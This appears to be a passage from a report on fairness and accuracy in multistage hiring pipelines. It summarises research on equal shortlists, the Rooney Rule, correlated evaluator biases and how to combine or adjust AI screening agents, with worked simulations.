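Many employers try to make hiring fairer by changing the shortlist, but later decisions can undo the change. In 2016, Facebook gave recruiters a point for each candidate hired and a bonus point if the hire added to diversity. The managers and engineers who made the final decisions had no such incentive, and they turned down many of the candidates who would have earned recruiters the bonus point. Many recruiters then went back to their usual methods, as Parasurama and Ipeirotis recount in *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (2023).

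A similar thing can happen when managers are unbiased. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) models an algorithm that shortlists equal numbers of men and women from a mostly male pool, followed by a manager who applies one standard to everyone. To reach equal numbers, the algorithm has to use a lower cutoff for women. If the manager judges people exactly as the algorithm does, the women added to the shortlist rank below everyone who would have made it anyway, so the same people get hired as without the equal shortlist. If the two judgments are unrelated, about half of the hires are women. The more the manager agrees with the algorithm, the less the equal shortlist increases the share of women hired.

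Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated the agreement from about 799,000 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology firms. The correlation averaged 0.43 and was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because a résumé gives better evidence of technical skills. They then simulated equal shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants.

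| Women's share | Applicants | Shortlist | Finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All these jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical jobs | 23% | 50% | 36% |

These figures could lead an auditor to blame the wrong stage. If a shortlist is half women and the finalists are 41% women, women passed the manager's stage at about 0.69 times the men's rate. In engineering, the ratio is 0.56. Both ratios fail the four-fifths rule, even though the simulated manager held everyone to the same standard.

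The firms recorded only yes-or-no decisions, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis trained one model to predict the screeners' choices and another to predict the managers'. Both models used the same résumés and job descriptions, so they can't capture anything a manager learned only in the interview. As a result, 0.43 may overstate how closely the real judgments agree.

The proposed remedy is a complementary screener. It shortlists equal numbers of men and women but picks people whom the manager is likely to score similarly. In simulations of seven screening methods, it produced the highest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. The data include no test of it by an employer, and the measure of quality was simulated.

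The model also applies to choices that don't involve group membership. If two screeners predict performance equally well, the employer should usually buy the one that agrees less with the next decision-maker, because it adds more new information. Training a screener to predict what the manager will like increases agreement, so the screener adds less. Low agreement is an advantage only when accuracy is equal, since a screener that picked people at random would also agree with the manager only by chance.

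Interview rules have a similar weakness. The US National Football League's Rooney Rule, adopted in 2003, required teams to interview at least one minority candidate for each head-coach vacancy. By 2023, 56% of S&P 500 companies reported a similar policy for senior jobs. In *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues ask what such rules achieve when employers are unbiased and two groups of candidates are equally good, but pre-interview information is less reliable for one group.

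Suppose each group has 1,000 candidates, and the best 100 in each are good enough to hire. Pre-interview scores correlate with true quality at 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the employer interviews the top 100 scorers from each group and the interviews reveal true quality, it will hire about 56 people from the first group and 39 from the second, because the scores screened out more of the second group's good candidates before the interviews. In some versions of the model, the employer interviews more people from the second group than from the first and still hires fewer.

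One employer's rule can also affect hiring at others. When only the more desirable of two firms adopts the rule, it interviews more borderline candidates from the disadvantaged group. The other firm may then interview fewer of them and take the borderline candidates whom the first firm dropped. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues found cases where total hiring from the disadvantaged group fell.

The league's own record is poor. Between 2015 and 2022, Black candidates got about a third of the interviews but only 8 of the 56 vacancies. However, the analyses behind those figures found that race was the strongest statistical difference between the people hired and the people turned down, which is at least as consistent with biased final decisions as with the model's explanation. *Fair Funnels* (2026) also examines which interventions work in multistage hiring.

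### Changing who judges and how their scores combine

Arbuzov uses the model of lasting bias and fresh noise introduced earlier to simulate whole arrangements of evaluators. Averaging several scores removes noise, but it can't remove a bias that the evaluators share. If *k* evaluators' biases have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent evaluators who would remove bias equally well is:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

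If twelve evaluators' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent evaluators would. Averaging still cuts noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the panel's scores will look very consistent but remain almost as biased as one member's. An employer that averages scores from twelve copies of one model should expect much the same.

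Arbuzov also compared two ways of using three interviewers to hire 10% of applicants. Hires were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed when the employer averaged the interviewers' scores than when each interviewer in turn could veto an applicant, because with vetoes the decision in effect depends on the lowest of three noisy scores. But averaging takes three interviews per applicant, while vetoes take about 1.45. For 1,000 applicants and 100 hires, averaging would take roughly 1,550 extra interviews to gain one or two successful hires. Few employers would pay recruiters for that, though it might be worthwhile with AI interviews.

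Choosing between averaging and vetoes made little difference to bias. Arbuzov measured how much a group's share of hires varied from one employer to another. Making the three interviewers' biases identical instead of unrelated raised that variation by about 55% under either rule. An employer that wants to reduce the effect of bias should therefore change the interviewers, and choose how to combine their scores based on what interviews cost.

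Many pipelines give the last decision to one person. In another simulation, two eight-person panels screened applicants, and then either a new eight-person panel or one executive made the final decision. Half of the applicants belonged to a group that was no better or worse than the rest.

| Biases within each panel | Who makes the last cut | Variation between firms in the group's share of hires | Hires who succeed |
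|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | New panel | 8.4 points | 86.2% |
| Unrelated | One executive | 13.9 points | 83.9% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | New panel | 17.5 points | 85.9% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | One executive | 15.0 points | 83.9% |

When the executive decides after a panel whose members have varied biases, an applicant's chances depend more on which firm they apply to, and the people hired are slightly worse. When the panel's members think alike, adding the executive reduces this variation between firms, but only because one person's judgment is noisier, which weakens the effect of every bias and of quality. In a separate run with unrelated biases, making the executive one of eight panel members cut the variation from 14.3 points to 8.5, so this looks like the better arrangement when an employer wants a senior person involved.

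A last simulation shows why the largest gap in pass rates can be a poor guide to where the bias is. Each of six successive stages passed half of the people who reached it and had the same bias in favour of one group. The difference in pass rates fell from 6.8 percentage points at the first stage to 1.6 at the sixth, because people in the favoured group had needed less true quality to reach the later stages. An employer that corrected only the first stage would leave five equally biased stages in place.

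Arbuzov has not estimated any of the bias settings from a real panel, and the simulated evaluators never read one another's notes, though real AI agents often do. The results are more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. An employer can estimate the settings for its own agents from repeated scores on known cases.

### Matching the change to the diagnosis

The table lists the main changes available. The last column shows what the evaluator should measure across the whole pipeline, because a change can improve one stage without affecting who gets hired.

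| Change | Diagnosis that calls for it | What should move |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cutoff | The scores are valid, but many qualified people fall just below the mark | More qualified applicants selected, out of everyone who applied |
| Merge stages into one score | People who are strong overall fail because of one weak result | Better later performance among hires, for the same number hired |
| Carry the original file forward | Planting an error in a summary changes final decisions | Fewer final decisions changed by the same planted error |
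| Use evaluators that err differently | Two stages make many of the same mistakes on known cases | Fewer unqualified people passing every stage |
| Drop a redundant stage | Removing the stage leaves almost the same people selected | Lower cost and waiting time, with the list of hires unchanged |
| Add human review | The agents make mistakes that a person with the file can catch | Fewer qualified people among the final rejections |

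Several of these changes have side effects. Merging stages brings the extra cost of compensatory scoring and makes each criterion's effect harder to audit. Using evaluators that make different errors usually screens out some additional qualified people. Before dropping a stage, the employer should also test removing it together with any similar stage.

Moving a cutoff works best when the mistakes are close to it. In the random-admission example, the agent had rejected about 250 qualified people. Lowering the cutoff to include the 1,000 people just below it would recover about 150 of them. Recovering the other 100 would mean advancing 9,000 more people, so the employer needs a better screen to find them.

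The employer can also replace the cutoff with a fixed number of places. Arbuzov simulated filling ten places from 100 candidates as the quality of the pool shifted. Taking the top ten captured 96% of the best achievable quality however much the pool shifted. A cutoff set in advance captured 85% with no shift and 64% with the largest shift, mostly because it left places unfilled. But under this rule of fixed places, an applicant's chance depends on who else applied that week.

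Where the agents can rerun stored applications, the employer can test each change separately and then the most promising ones together.

The version of the running example in which two of the three agents make identical errors shows how two changes combine. One change replaces the duplicate with an agent that has the same error rates but errs independently. The other lowers all three pass marks a little. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, lowering an agent's pass mark enough to pass 93.2% of qualified people instead of 90% also raises the share of unqualified people it passes from 30% to 37.7%.

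| Chain | Qualified people selected (of 200) | Unqualified people selected (of 800) | Qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents identical, one independent | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| Duplicate replaced | 146 | 22 | 87% |
| Duplicate replaced and pass marks lowered | 162 | 43 | 79% |

Replacing the duplicate removes 50 unqualified people but also removes 16 qualified ones. Lowering the pass marks brings those 16 back, so with both changes the chain passes as many qualified people as the original and 29 fewer unqualified ones. An auditor who tested each agent separately would find it passing more unqualified people than before, and might conclude that the change made screening worse. A real replacement would probably share some errors with the other agents, so the gain would be smaller.

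Human review could replace the lower pass marks. Suppose a recruiter rereads the first agent's 580 rejections and sends the people they approve on to the other two agents. If the recruiter has the same error rates as an agent but makes errors independently, the chain would select about 160 qualified and 37 unqualified people. The share of qualified people would be slightly higher than with lower pass marks, but the recruiter would have to read 580 applications, only 20 of them from qualified people.
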